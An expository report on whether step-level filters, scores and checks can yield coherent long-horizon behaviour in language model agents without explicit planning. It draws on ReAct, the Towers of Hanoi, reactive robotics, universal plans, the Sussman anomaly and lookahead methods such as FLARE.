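# Can local constraints produce coherent long-horizon behaviour in language model agents without explicit planning?

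## What counts as a local constraint, a plan and coherent behaviour

A language model agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out a task over many steps. The model receives a description of the task and chooses an action, such as a web search, a command to an operating system or an edit to a file. The surrounding software executes the action and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses the next action. Finding a date on a website may take five such rounds, while building a working program from a specification can take thousands.

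The model picks one action at a time, so nothing in the loop itself ties step 900 to the purpose of step 3. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, describes agents that forget an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift away from the goal. Some researchers hold that rules, scores and checks on each step are enough to prevent these failures, while others argue that an agent has to work out the consequences of its actions before it takes them. A well-trained model may also do some of that work internally while appearing to produce only a single next step. The dispute is partly about facts and partly about the word "planning", which covers several quite different things.

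### The loop and its vocabulary

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a widely used way of prompting agents, defines the agent's context at step t as cₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ), the record of its observations and actions so far. A policy π(aₜ | cₜ) gives the probability of each possible next action. The context differs from the state, which is the actual situation the agent acts on, including, for example, files on the disk that it has never opened. The harness is the software that runs the loop, supplies tools and memory, and applies checks. Chen and colleagues report that the same model often completes longer tasks in a better harness, so a long successful run is not necessarily due to the model.

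The horizon of a task is its length. Chen and colleagues count it in sequential decisions or actions, while other researchers use the time a skilled person would need. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human time, that it completes at a fixed success rate, often 50%. A long horizon does not always require a long context, since a harness can summarise or discard most of the record between steps.

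The value function V(s) is the total reward an agent can expect from state s onwards if it keeps following its policy. When the reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, V(s) is the probability that the agent eventually finishes the task from s.

An explicit plan is a sequence of future steps or subgoals that exists before the agent carries it out and that the agent uses to choose its actions. For tasks with exact rules, *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) takes its precise definition of when a plan works from classical planning. A task consists of states S, actions A, a start state s₀, a set of goal states G and a transition function γ, where γ(s, a) is the state that follows action a in state s. An action is applicable in s if γ(s, a) exists. A plan is executable if every action is applicable in the state where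 the agent would take it, and valid if it also ends in a goal state.

The same researchers compare systems that must hand over a complete plan in advance with agents that alternate between acting and observing. Acting is never the harder setting if the agent has enough calls, because it can always draw up the complete plan first and then execute it. Yet the best configuration solved 78% of the solvable tasks by handing over a plan, and no configuration solved more than 40% by acting. The agents mostly acted without inspecting the state. Being able to produce a plan evidently does not ensure that an agent will use one during a run.

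Chen and colleagues define coherence as consistency with "a single evolving representation of the goal and the plan toward it". Under this definition an agent without a plan could never be coherent, which partly answers this report's question by definition. A more neutral definition, based only on behaviour, is that a run is coherent if its steps stay consistent with one another and keep serving the same goal. Coherence in this sense is distinct from success, since an agent can pursue one goal sensibly for 500 steps and then fail on a single illegal action, or reach the goal by luck without behaving coherently.

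### Three kinds of local constraint

A local constraint is a rule, score or check that applies to one step and uses only what is available at that step. The term covers three mechanisms that differ in what they can do.

A filter removes actions before the model chooses. For example, in one of the test domains of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, a server can take on another load only if it has spare capacity. A filter would remove every assignment to a full server, but it would not help the model choose among the remaining assignments.

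A step score ranks actions. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, write it as a function û(s, a) that assigns a number to each action in each state, and call a policy greedy if it always takes the action with the highest number. They deliberately do not assume that û estimates the long-run return, which is what distinguishes a step score from a value function. If û(s, a) did equal the best return achievable after taking a, greedy choice would be optimal, because the score would already account for the whole future.

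A check with repair works on a step the model has already proposed or taken. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) send each small step to several separate model calls, discard any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, and accept the first answer to lead every other by three votes. A more familiar example is a coding agent that edits a file, runs the test suite and fixes whatever broke.

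An agent can repair an error only if the error shows up soon and the agent can still undo it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues built an environment with both repairable and irreparable errors. A call that names a non-existent object returns an error message and leaves the state unchanged, so the agent can try again. An action whose preconditions do not hold ends the run.

### The Towers of Hanoi with three disks

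The Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle Édouard Lucas invented in 1883, is small enough to illustrate all of this. Three disks are stacked by size on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player moves one disk at a time from the top of a pile and may never put it on a smaller disk. The goal is to move the whole tower to the third peg. There are 3³ = 27 legal positions, and the shortest solution takes 2³ − 1 = 7 moves.

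Start with a filter and nothing else: the agent picks at random, with equal probability, among the legal moves. Alekseyev and Berger (2013), in *Solving the Tower of Hanoi with Random Moves*, proved that with n disks the expected number of moves to the third peg is

(3ⁿ − 1)(5ⁿ − 3ⁿ) / (2 · 3ⁿ⁻¹)

For three disks that comes to 1274/9, or about 141.6 moves, roughly twenty times the minimum. For ten disks the formula gives about 14.6 million moves, against a minimum of 1,023. Every move in these walks is legal, but the walks aren't coherent in any useful sense. They eventually reach the goal only because a player can always take a move back, so the puzzle has no dead ends, meaning positions from which the goal can't be reached.

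A natural step score to add is the number of disks on the third peg. A greedy agent first moves the smallest disk to the third peg, for a score of 1. It then moves the middle disk to the second peg, which keeps the score at 1. The shortest solution now requires moving the smallest disk off the third peg, which would lower the score to 0, so the agent instead moves the middle disk back and forth between the first two pegs forever. A check that forbids returning to an earlier position breaks the loop, but it leaves the smallest disk with two possible moves. Both score 0, and only one is on the shortest route.

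A different local rule does far better:

- If the last move did not move the smallest disk, move the smallest disk one peg along in a fixed direction (first to third, third to second, second to first).
- If the last move did move the smallest disk, make the only legal move that does not involve it.

Applied from the start, with disk 1 as the smallest, this alternating rule produces the shortest solution.

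| Move | Disk | From | To | Disks on the third peg afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | first | third | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | first | second | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | third | second | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | first | third | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | second | first | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | second | third | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | first | third | 3 |

The rule needs only the current position and a memory of which disk moved last. An agent that follows it never considers later positions or compares its position with the goal, so the rule is as local as the legality rule. But the solution is built into the choice of direction, which someone had to work out by analysing the whole puzzle. That choice encodes both the target peg and the fact that the number of disks is odd. Reversing the direction would move the tower to the second peg in the same seven-move pattern.

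Computing a score can require the same kind of work. Suppose the agent scores each position by the number of moves on the shortest route to the goal. Greedy choice then also solves the puzzle in seven moves, but computing the score means working backwards from the goal through the positions. A rule can therefore be local in form even when the behaviour it produces depends on foresight.

Meyerson and colleagues used the alternating rule, with the direction for an even number of disks, in a run of more than a million moves without an error. They put the rule in every prompt to test whether models can execute a strategy separately from whether they can discover one, so the run is evidence about execution rather than discovery. They also mention that models suggest this strategy more often than any other when they aren't given one, so models may have been able to discover it themselves.

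### Where the planning sits

In the Hanoi example, the designers do the planning before the agent starts and give it a rule it can follow without further thought. Planning could also occur in at least three other places.

A plan can be text that the agent writes. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2026) models an agent that can write a plan in ordinary language and keep it in its context while choosing later actions. Such a plan is easy to see, but it may have little influence on what the agent does. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera et al., 2026) tested models that wrote a plan and then acted with it in their context. On ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, only 21 to 28% of runs, depending on the model, carried out the declared steps in order, even though the measure allowed extra actions in between. Some of these departures may have been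 sensible reactions to surprises. But a list of steps that the agent writes and then ignores is not a plan in the sense that matters here, because it does not determine any of the agent's actions.

Planning can also happen in a search procedure around the model. The harness prompts the model for several candidate steps, follows each some way into the future and compares the results. *GATS* (2026) describes three well-known versions. Tree of Thoughts explores alternative lines of reasoning breadth-first or depth-first and uses the model to evaluate them. LATS uses the model to propose actions and estimate their value within Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. RAP also uses the model to predict the next state. This kind of search is lookahead in the strict sense, which means judging an action by simulating or searching what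 would follow from it.

Tree search takes a lot of computation. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, gives the computation required for Tree of Thoughts as bᵈ, for b branches at each of d levels. In three-disk Hanoi, where most positions offer three moves and the starting position offers two, an exhaustive search seven moves deep covers up to 1,458 sequences, only one of which solves the puzzle.

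A model can also plan in its internal computation, without writing anything down. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) offers a test for this. A model that has to write a second line rhyming with "grab it" could improvise word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end, or it could choose "rabbit" beforehand and build the line towards it. The researchers look for an early internal feature that promotes the later word, then suppress it and let the model continue. They count the model as planning if suppression changes the next word, changes something between that word and the rhyme, and removes "rabbit" from the output. If suppression makes a difference only immediately before the rhyme, they count the model as improvising. This definition is unusually testable, but it concerns words within one piece of text. An agent may have to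 follow a plan across hundreds of tool calls, and passing the test on a couplet is weak evidence that it can.

The borders between these places are blurry. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write out intermediate thinking before they answer. These models can weigh alternatives in text without an external search procedure, and the same survey describes them as having internalised the search. Wang and colleagues go further and treat reinforcement learning as planning done in advance, with the results stored in the model's parameters. On that view, a trained policy resembles the Hanoi rule, except that it was produced by training rather than by a mathematician.

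### One method, three labels

ReAct is the clearest example of how this affects the debate. Yao and colleagues added language to the agent's ordinary set of actions, so that at any step it may produce a "thought" instead of acting on the environment. A thought doesn't change the environment, but it is added to the context and can influence later choices. Some thoughts extract a fact from a search result or note progress, and others are plainly plans, such as "I need to search x, find y, then find z".

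Paglieri and colleagues classify ReAct as an "always-plan" strategy because it prompts the model to reason before every action. Wang and colleagues list ReAct among the methods that lack explicit lookahead. Oota and colleagues use it as their "no-planning" baseline and, elsewhere in the paper, as their "implicit-planning" baseline.

These labels conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different things. Paglieri and colleagues ask whether the agent reasons in text before it acts. Wang and colleagues ask whether it simulates the outcomes of several candidate actions and compares them to choose one, which a thought listing three steps does not do. "Always" is also too strong for the original method. Yao and colleagues alternated thoughts and actions in question answering, but in tasks with many actions, such as ALFWorld, they let the model decide when to insert a thought, and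 thoughts were sparse. A ReAct agent therefore writes explicit plans at some steps and performs no systematic lookahead, but neither fact establishes what happens inside the model.

The choice of label affects how readers interpret an experiment. If a ReAct agent fails on a long task, a reader who follows Paglieri and colleagues may suspect too much planning, while one who follows Wang and colleagues will see too little. The agent's thoughts may also have had little effect. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task, rather than to the interleaving of reasoning with action.

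## The view that local rules are enough

Researchers argued over whether agents need plans long before language models existed. Much of the case for local rules goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of artificial intelligence. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, he describes an ant crossing a beach on its way home. The ant has only a general sense of where home is and deals with each obstacle as it meets it, angling up a steep dune or going around a pebble. Drawn on paper, its winding track could pass for that of a skier on a rocky slope or a boat tacking between islands. Simon concludes that most of the path's complexity comes from the beach.

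He treats this as a hypothesis to test by giving a small machine a few rules, such as climbing steep slopes at an angle and going around anything impassable, and seeing how far its behaviour differs from the ant's. He then extends the hypothesis to human thinking, provided that a person's stored memories count as part of the environment. If he is right, a sense of direction and a handful of responses, together with the environment, could produce long and varied behaviour in an agent without a long and varied plan.

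Simon also concedes that it is easy to trap the ant "into deep detours", since it ignores obstacles it has not yet reached. He did not side with the researchers who later built on his example. *Models of Environment* (2016) notes that he preferred symbolic models of thought to theories of "situated action", which explain behaviour by the circumstances in which it takes place.

### Programs and robots that act without a plan

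*Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes a program that plays the video game Pengo in roughly the way the ant crosses the beach. As Spector explains in *Situated Activity*, the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks, bees chase the penguin and kill it if they get close enough, and both sides can change the maze by kicking blocks so that they slide.

At each moment, Pengi's visual component picks out objects by their role, such as "the bee that is chasing me" or "the block I am pushing", and a fixed logic circuit uses them to choose an action. The screen then changes and the cycle repeats. Because the circuit refers to roles, one rule about the chasing bee covers every bee in every position. Some roles refer to the near future, such as the block that a sliding block is about to hit, but Pengi doesn't combine these predictions into a sequence of moves. It also keeps no record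 of where every block and bee is, whereas a conventional planner of the time would have recorded all their positions, searched for a winning sequence of moves and then carried it out, all while the bees kept moving.

Agre and Chapman call the result "apparently planful activity". They claim that people are continually deciding what to do now, and that this improvisation comes before any planning and continues to underlie it. They do not deny that people make plans.

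In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, described robots he had built in layers, each of which connected sensors to motors and worked on its own. In an early robot, the lowest layer steered away from obstacles. A second layer made the robot wander by setting a random heading about every ten seconds. A third detected distant places and steered towards them, overriding the random heading while the lowest layer continued to avoid collisions. To an observer, the robot appeared to be exploring the room, although it had no map of the room or plan for exploring it.

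A later retrospective with the same main title, *Intelligence without Representation*, quotes Brooks's answer to critics who thought he had banned all internal models. He allowed "partial models of the world" but rejected explicit representations of goals. The case for local rules doesn't require rejecting explicit goals. A language model agent is given its goal as text, and a user can change it by editing a sentence, whereas Brooks would have had to build a new layer.

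### Plans as maps

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, made a related argument about people. *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), which she turned into a book in 1987, begins by comparing two ways of navigating at sea. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before responding. A navigator from Truk, a Pacific island group, sets out for a destination and steers by the wind, waves, current and stars. He can point to the destination at any moment but can't describe his course. Suchman takes the comparison from earlier anthropologists and argues that all purposeful action, planned or not, is essentially like the Trukese navigator's.

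Suchman argues that a plan always leaves out most of what the action will involve. She compares it to a map, which can omit detail because the traveller can also look at the terrain. A person following a plan likewise has to look at the situation to work out what each item means there. People use plans to think about an action beforehand and to explain it afterwards, but the plan does not determine how they carry it out. The agents that Oota and colleagues observed fit this description fairly well, since they wrote plans and then mostly departed from them.

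Suchman tested the opposite view on a large photocopier with a computerised help system. The designers had written out the steps of each procedure, and the system used sensors to follow the user's progress. In one session, two people wanted four copies of a multi-page document. The instructions were to load all the pages at once, but they put in only the first, as older machines required. The sensors detected a document, the system displayed the next instruction, and the machine made four copies of page one. One of the users then loaded page two and waited for the system to respond, but it would not continue until she removed the original.

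Suchman attributed the problem to the machine's very limited access to the user's situation. This supports the demand for fresh and detailed feedback, but it also counts against relying too heavily on local checks. The users loaded a sheet and pressed the start button, and every step passed the machine's check, but the run still went wrong. The checks detected the effect of each action but missed what the users were trying to do.

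### The termite-inspired construction robots

Neither Pengi nor Brooks's robots were guaranteed to reach a particular distant goal. Werfel, Petersen and Nagpal (2014), in *Designing Collective Behavior in a Termite-Inspired Robot Construction Team*, provided such a guarantee for small robots that build structures out of square bricks. They modelled the robots' coordination on stigmergy, which the Wyss Institute's *Robotic construction crew needs no foreman* describes as a kind of implicit communication in which termites observe the changes others have made to their surroundings and act accordingly.

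A user first specifies the finished building. Before any robot moves, a program called a compiler turns this design into a floor plan, which gives every site a target height and every pair of adjacent sites a permitted direction of travel. The directions must let a robot reach every site and leave again without climbing more than one brick at a time, and no route may form a loop. The compiler assigns directions one row at a time. When a loop appears, or a site loses its last usable way in or out, the compiler backs up and tries another choice. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of sites, although Werfel and colleagues expect typical buildings to be much easier. For some buildings, no valid set of directions exists.

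Every robot receives the same floor plan and follows the same procedure. It fetches a brick, follows the edge of the structure counterclockwise to the entrance, climbs on and moves in the permitted directions. At each site it may place its brick if three conditions hold:

- The site is still below its target height.
- Each neighbouring site that leads into it is higher, or has already reached its own target.
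- Each neighbouring site that it leads to has the same height, unless their target heights differ by more than one brick, in which case robots never cross there.

The robot then moves one site ahead and places the brick on the site it has just left. Suppose the building is a single line with an entrance brick followed by sites A, B and C, whose target heights are 2, 2 and 1. The conditions produce this order.

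| Brick | Placed on | Heights of A, B and C afterwards | Unfinished site passed over first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 1, 0, 0 | none |
| 2 | B | 1, 1, 0 | A, because B was lower |
| 3 | A | 2, 1, 0 | none |
| 4 | C | 2, 1, 1 | B, because C was lower |
| 5 | B | 2, 2, 1 | none |

No robot stores this sequence. Each one compares a few heights, and the partly finished wall records what the earlier robots did. The conditions also keep the heights of neighbouring sites within one brick of each other wherever a robot has to pass, so no robot's brick blocks the others.

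Werfel and colleagues prove that any number of robots following these rules will always complete the building. If a site still needs a brick but the rules forbid placing one there, the obstacle must be a neighbouring site that also needs a brick. That site may be blocked by another in the same way, but because the routes contain no loops, the chain must end at a site where the rules allow a brick. Construction therefore never stalls. This guarantee matters because the robots never remove a brick, so the task, unlike the Towers of Hanoi, has many dead ends. The rules prevent the robots from reaching any of them.

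The robots exchange no messages about the work, though they emit ultrasonic pulses to avoid collisions. The physical trials were small, with three robots, 48 bricks and a person reloading the supply by hand. National Geographic's *Inspired by Swarming Termites, Robots Can Build Without Supervision* describes the three robots assembling four stairs that reached four blocks high. Most of the case that the robots can construct large buildings therefore rests on the proof.

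Werfel and colleagues warn against confusing the compiler's output with a traditional plan, since it lists no actions and leaves open how many robots take part and in what order they work. They are right under the definition of an explicit plan used here. But the compiler checked the whole building for problems before the first robot picked up a brick, and every robot carries a complete description of the finished result. As with the direction of travel in the Hanoi rule, the foresight was supplied in advance. Finding local rules that produce a chosen outcome is also harder than predicting what given rules will do, and Werfel and colleagues describe it in their abstract as "in general still less understood". In *Self-organizing robots* (2014), Nagpal allowed that the best system might lie somewhere between central control and none.

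### A stored response for every situation

Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed preparing an agent for every situation it might meet. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* defines a universal plan as a function from states to operators, which are the actions available to the agent. The agent looks at the current state, takes the stored action and looks again. An accident or even deliberate sabotage does not ruin the plan, because the resulting state also has a stored action. The approach still requires planning, since a planning program constructs the entire universal plan in advance.

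Ginsberg (1989) objected in *Universal Planning* that the table would be too big. Even if it took no effort to compute, he argued, its size must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain. If n yes-or-no facts describe a situation, the table may have to cover 2ⁿ states. Twenty facts give about a million, and a hundred give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Ginsberg concluded that an agent can't act on observation alone and must do some inference at the moment of acting.

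A short rule can sometimes replace a very long table, and Ginsberg's argument allows for this. *Towards Efficient Universal* (2000) reports that he used a counting argument to claim that *almost all* interesting universal plans take up an infeasible amount of space. The reasoning is easy to reconstruct. With k possible actions there are k^(2ⁿ) different tables. Telling them all apart takes about 2ⁿ log₂ k bits, so only a tiny fraction of them can have a much shorter description. But most of those tables assign actions to states at random, and nobody needs an agent that behaves like that. Schoppers's defence rested largely on the point that real planning problems have structure. His reply, listed in AI Magazine's *Vol. 10 No. 4* (1989), was titled "In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches", and a cache is a store of already computed results.

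Nine different blocks can stand on a large table in 4,596,553 arrangements. An agent can build a particular tower from any of these arrangements by following two rules, without storing a move for each one. If any pile of two or more blocks is not a correct beginning of the tower, the agent moves the top block of that pile to the table. If there is no such pile, it adds the next block to the tower. The rules don't always give the shortest route, but they work because no move makes the tower unreachable. A later section examines this kind of condition.

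Chapman's *Penguins Can Make Cake* answers Ginsberg by describing Blockhead, a program related to Pengi that efficiently solves the "fruitcake problem", which Ginsberg had argued was infeasible for universal plans. Chapman thought Ginsberg was mistaken to treat Pengi as an approximation to a universal plan and thus open to the same objection. He also wrote that plans are "not necessary—or necessarily useful—in activity", the bluntest statement of the general position in the exchange. One block-stacking program is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it does show that a system can handle exponentially many situations without exponentially many rules.

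### What a language model changes

A language model will propose an action for almost any situation described in text, as a universal plan would, but nobody has to list the situations in a table first. It can propose an action in an unfamiliar file system, for example, because it generalises from the thousands of similar ones it encountered in training.

The counting argument still applies to language models, however. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. With four possible actions, that is enough to store an arbitrary choice of action for every combination of at most 42 yes-or-no facts, and a modest software project involves far more facts than that. The model can choose well only where good choices follow patterns that its parameters capture, which is Schoppers's defence again. Where the right action depends on an unfamiliar combination of details, the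 model may generalise to an action that is plausible but wrong.

A language model also differs from a lookup table in that it computes something before each action, and a reasoning model may write several pages first. It therefore meets Ginsberg's demand for thought between observing and acting. The remaining dispute is whether that thought has to be about the future.

The environment has also changed. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, proposed operating systems and databases as real-world settings for agents, and many language model agents now work in such settings. Software returns error messages, keeps a record of the work, and often lets an agent undo its changes. Agre and Horswill (1997), in *Lifeworld Analysis*, argue that agents simplify their later decisions by maintaining conventions in their surroundings. One of their examples is a cooking program that can track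 its progress by where it leaves things. A coding agent that leaves a failing test for the next unfinished feature relies on the same principle.

Together, these points give the modern claim that a capable model does not need a plan made in advance if it receives fresh feedback at every step and its work passes through good checks. Yao and colleagues support the part about feedback, since they designed ReAct to let an agent correct its reasoning using what it finds as it works. Meyerson and colleagues argue most clearly for checks, suggesting that correcting errors at every small step could eventually handle problems on the scale of whole organisations. Neither group goes as far as Chapman did. Meyerson and colleagues also included the strategy in their Hanoi prompts, and a company's problems rarely come with a strategy supplied.

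## The view that an agent must look ahead explicitly

The case for lookahead often starts from a three-block puzzle called the Sussman anomaly. Gerald Sussman's *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition* presented HACKER, a program that kept a library of procedures for familiar types of problem and wrote a new one when none applied. Many planners of the early 1970s split a goal into parts and finished one part before starting the next, and the puzzle exposed a weakness in this method.

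Blocks A and B stand on the table, and C stands on A. The agent may move one block at a time from the top of a pile, and it has to end with A on B and B on C. If it tries to get A on B first, it moves C to the table and A onto B, but then it can't put B on C without taking A off again. If it puts B on C first, that takes one move, but A is now at the bottom of a pile of three, so the agent has to take B off again to reach it.

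The shortest solution has three moves and switches between the two parts of the goal: C to the table, B onto C, A onto B. The course notes *BLOCKS WORLD* count picking up and putting down as separate steps. A planner that first tries to get A onto B produces ten steps there, and four cancel out because the agent puts A on B and then takes it off again.

A step score causes the same problem. If the score is the number of goal conditions that hold, it is 0 at the start and 2 at the end. The agent has three possible first moves.

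| First move | Score straight after it | Best score one move later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C to the table | 0 | 1 |
| C onto B | 0 | 0 |
| B onto C | 1 | 0 |

A greedy agent puts B onto C because only that move raises the score. Its only legal move is then to take B off again, so it repeats these two moves forever. An agent that uses the same score to judge positions one move further ahead puts C on the table first. If it continues this way and stops at the goal, it finds the three-move solution.

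Even so, the anomaly doesn't show that every agent has to look ahead, because the two block-stacking rules from the previous section also solve it in three moves. The pile with C on A is not a correct beginning of the tower, so the agent moves C to the table, then puts B on C and A on B. Some local rules fail on the puzzle, including very natural ones, but a designer who knows the domain can write rules that work.

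### Three results about greedy choice

Wang and colleagues give the general argument for lookahead. They treat step-by-step reasoning as greedy choice on a step score û(s, a), and they blame this way of choosing for incoherent behaviour on long tasks. To separate it from other causes of failure, they study environments without chance or hidden information. An action a in state s always leads to the same next state, and each step earns a reward r̂. The return of a run τ with H steps is the sum of its rewards:

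R(τ) = r̂(s₀, a₀, s₁) + r̂(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … + r̂(s_{H−1}, a_{H−1}, s_H)

They first prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. For any score that ranks action a above action b in some state, there is an environment in which a leads to a state whose only exit gives no reward, while b leads to a state whose only exit gives a reward of M. The greedy agent takes a and misses M, which can be arbitrarily large.

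Beam search, which keeps the B highest-scoring partial sequences instead of just one, does no better in the worst case. Wang and colleagues give the agent B + 1 decoy actions, each with a score of 1 and no reward behind it, and one good action with a score of 0 that leads to M. The decoys fill the beam, so the agent discards the good action after the first step, before any reward has appeared.

A single step of lookahead, however, can be enough. In the environment with actions a and b, an agent that simulates each action and the move after it finds a total reward of 0 for a and M for b, so it chooses b. "One step" here must mean one step beyond the action itself, because the proof adds two rewards. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues define lookahead of depth 1 so that it counts only one reward. An agent with that limit would find no reward for either action, fall back on the step score and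 choose a.

The same appendix turns the argument against lookahead. If each reward arrives just after the simulation stops, an agent that looks k steps ahead can fall short of the best return by at least

R_max × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋

where R_max is the largest single reward and the brackets mean rounding down. For a run of 100 steps and a depth of 3, the loss is 24 times the largest reward. No fixed depth of search is safe in the worst case, then, and the benefit of lookahead on a real task depends on how soon the consequences of a bad choice show up.

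### FLARE and the knowledge-graph experiments

Wang and colleagues argue that coherent planning requires an agent to simulate futures, to let their outcomes change its view of earlier actions, and to commit to only a little at a time. Their method, FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), does this with Monte Carlo tree search. Before every action it runs 16 simulations, in roughly the following way:

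1. The language model proposes up to eight actions for a state.
2. The harness follows them into simulated futures up to three steps deep. At each state it picks the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + c√(log N(s) / (N(s, a) + 1)). Q is the average result of the action so far, and N counts visits, so the second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried.
3. A language model compares several simulated sequences and gives each a score. If a new sequence closely resembles an old one, the harness reuses the old score.
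4. The harness passes the score back to every action in the sequence and updates their averages.

The agent then takes the action with the highest average and starts again from the state it reaches. It never commits to the rest of the simulated sequence, so a mistaken forecast can affect one action but does not have to determine the later ones.

The main experiments used questions about a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which named relations link people, places and things. To find the currency of a writer's native country, for example, an agent could go from the writer to a birthplace, then to a country, then to a currency. Each question came with part of the graph that contained at least one path to the right answer, so no agent could fail because the facts were missing.

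The researchers compared FLARE with greedy choice, beam search with a width of eight, and a simple lookahead that simulates two steps. The accuracy figures below are averages over two agent frameworks and four language models on ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ), whose questions typically need two to four links. The other columns combine CWQ with two more question sets.

| Method | Correct on CWQ | Takes a trap at the first step | Average step of first error | Recovers after first error |
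| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy single step | 59.8% | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search | 63.3% | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Simple lookahead | 66.5% | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |
| FLARE | 71.8% | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% |

FLARE also had the highest average on the other two question sets, and it sometimes made up for a smaller model. In one framework, the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1 scored 73.9% on CWQ with FLARE, against 68.6% for GPT-4o with greedy choice. In the other framework, the two were level. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain all of FLARE's advantage, since beam search and simple lookahead soon stopped improving with more tokens.

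The trap figures depend heavily on how Wang and colleagues define a trap, although they look like the most direct evidence of short-sightedness. An action counts as a trap if it ranks near the top on the step score and leads to a much worse position than some alternative. An agent that chooses by the step score will therefore almost inevitably take many traps.

The trap and accuracy figures also cannot describe the same set of outcomes. On CWQ alone, beam search took a trap 72.4% of the time and recovered from 11.1% of first errors. If those rates held for all questions, it could have answered at most about 36% of them, yet it averaged 63.3%. Perhaps the researchers measured traps on a subset of questions, or the models answered some questions from memory without reaching the answer in the graph. Either way, the trap rates are more useful for comparing methods than for estimating how often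 an agent goes wrong.

Wang and colleagues got better evidence by intervening on the first action. The methods performed about equally well when forced to begin with a correct action, and all of them failed when forced to begin with a trap. The first choice clearly mattered a great deal, and lookahead improved it. But the questions take two to four steps, so a three-step simulation often reaches the end, and the experiment tests lookahead where it covers nearly all of the relevant future. The same simulation would cover very little of the future for a coding agent with 900 steps to go.

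Wang and colleagues sorted 50 failed runs by hand for each method and question set. With FLARE, fewer failures came from a short-sighted early choice, and more came from going in circles or stopping before the answer. Neither problem is new to lookahead agents, but choosing a better first move doesn't fix them.

### Foresight or information

The propositions compare agents that have different information. The lookahead agent can use the true transitions and rewards, while the greedy agent has only û. The propositions don't require û to be related to later rewards, so the designer of the environment can put the reward wherever û is lowest. The results therefore show that a score unrelated to the future gives no guarantee about it, but not that a language model's preferences are unrelated to the future. A model may rank "make a backup" highly because its training data contain many accounts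 of people losing work they hadn't backed up.

The environment with the decoys provides a test of the difference. Suppose the lookahead agent had to add up û instead of the true rewards. Every score after the first step is 0 in this environment, so the agent would choose a decoy, as beam search does. Simulation helps here only because it gives the agent access to a reward that the score leaves out.

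But a greedy agent can need lookahead as well as information. If the agent in the first environment learned the true reward of its next step, it would find 0 for both actions and still not know which was better. To benefit, it would have to connect the later reward with its present choice, which is lookahead. The three-block puzzle supports lookahead even more clearly, because looking one move further solves it without changing how positions are scored. The agent must know the effect of each move, but so must a greedy agent that scores positions.

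The knowledge-graph experiments include both kinds of comparison. Greedy choice, beam search and simple lookahead all rank actions with the same signal, so the rise from 59.8% to 66.5% on CWQ between greedy choice and simple lookahead is a reasonable estimate of what two steps of foresight can add when an agent knows the transitions. The further rise to 71.8% with FLARE is harder to interpret, because FLARE both searches more thoroughly and replaces summed step scores with a language model that compares whole sequences. Wang and colleagues tested FLARE without its limit on candidate actions and without its memory of earlier sequences, but not without this judge. They also didn't give the greedy agent a similar judge, so part of the gain may come from better evaluation.

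Access to a simulator does not always help either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that process images and text try out actions before taking them. For tasks such as pushing boxes in Sokoban or crossing a frozen lake without falling in, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate. At each step, an agent could act in either the real environment or the copy.

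Most models did worse on average in these tasks when the simulator was available, with the GPT-5 family as the exception. Some agents hardly used it, and others misread the results or failed to act on them. Requiring agents to simulate before acting did not reliably help. Qian and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is deciding when to simulate, interpreting the outcome and using it in the decision. FLARE leaves much less of this to the model, because the harness selects what to simulate, averages the results and picks the best option. Its success is therefore stronger evidence for a complete search procedure than for giving an agent a simulator and relying on it to look ahead.

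### The challenge from trained policies

Wang and colleagues claim that better step-by-step reasoning is not enough for coherent planning, even when it comes from reinforcement learning. Their results on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, do not fit this claim well. ReAct alone completed 61.3% of tasks and ReAct with FLARE completed 77.8%, but a policy trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting completed 77.4%. The 0.4-point gap between the last two is less than one task out of the 200 used.

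They classify this trained policy as having partial lookahead and partial value propagation, since it can consider the future in its written thinking. That seems fair, but if a model can look ahead by writing, the argument for lookahead is no longer enough to show that the agent needs a search procedure around it. The agent may only need training that leads it to think about the right consequences.

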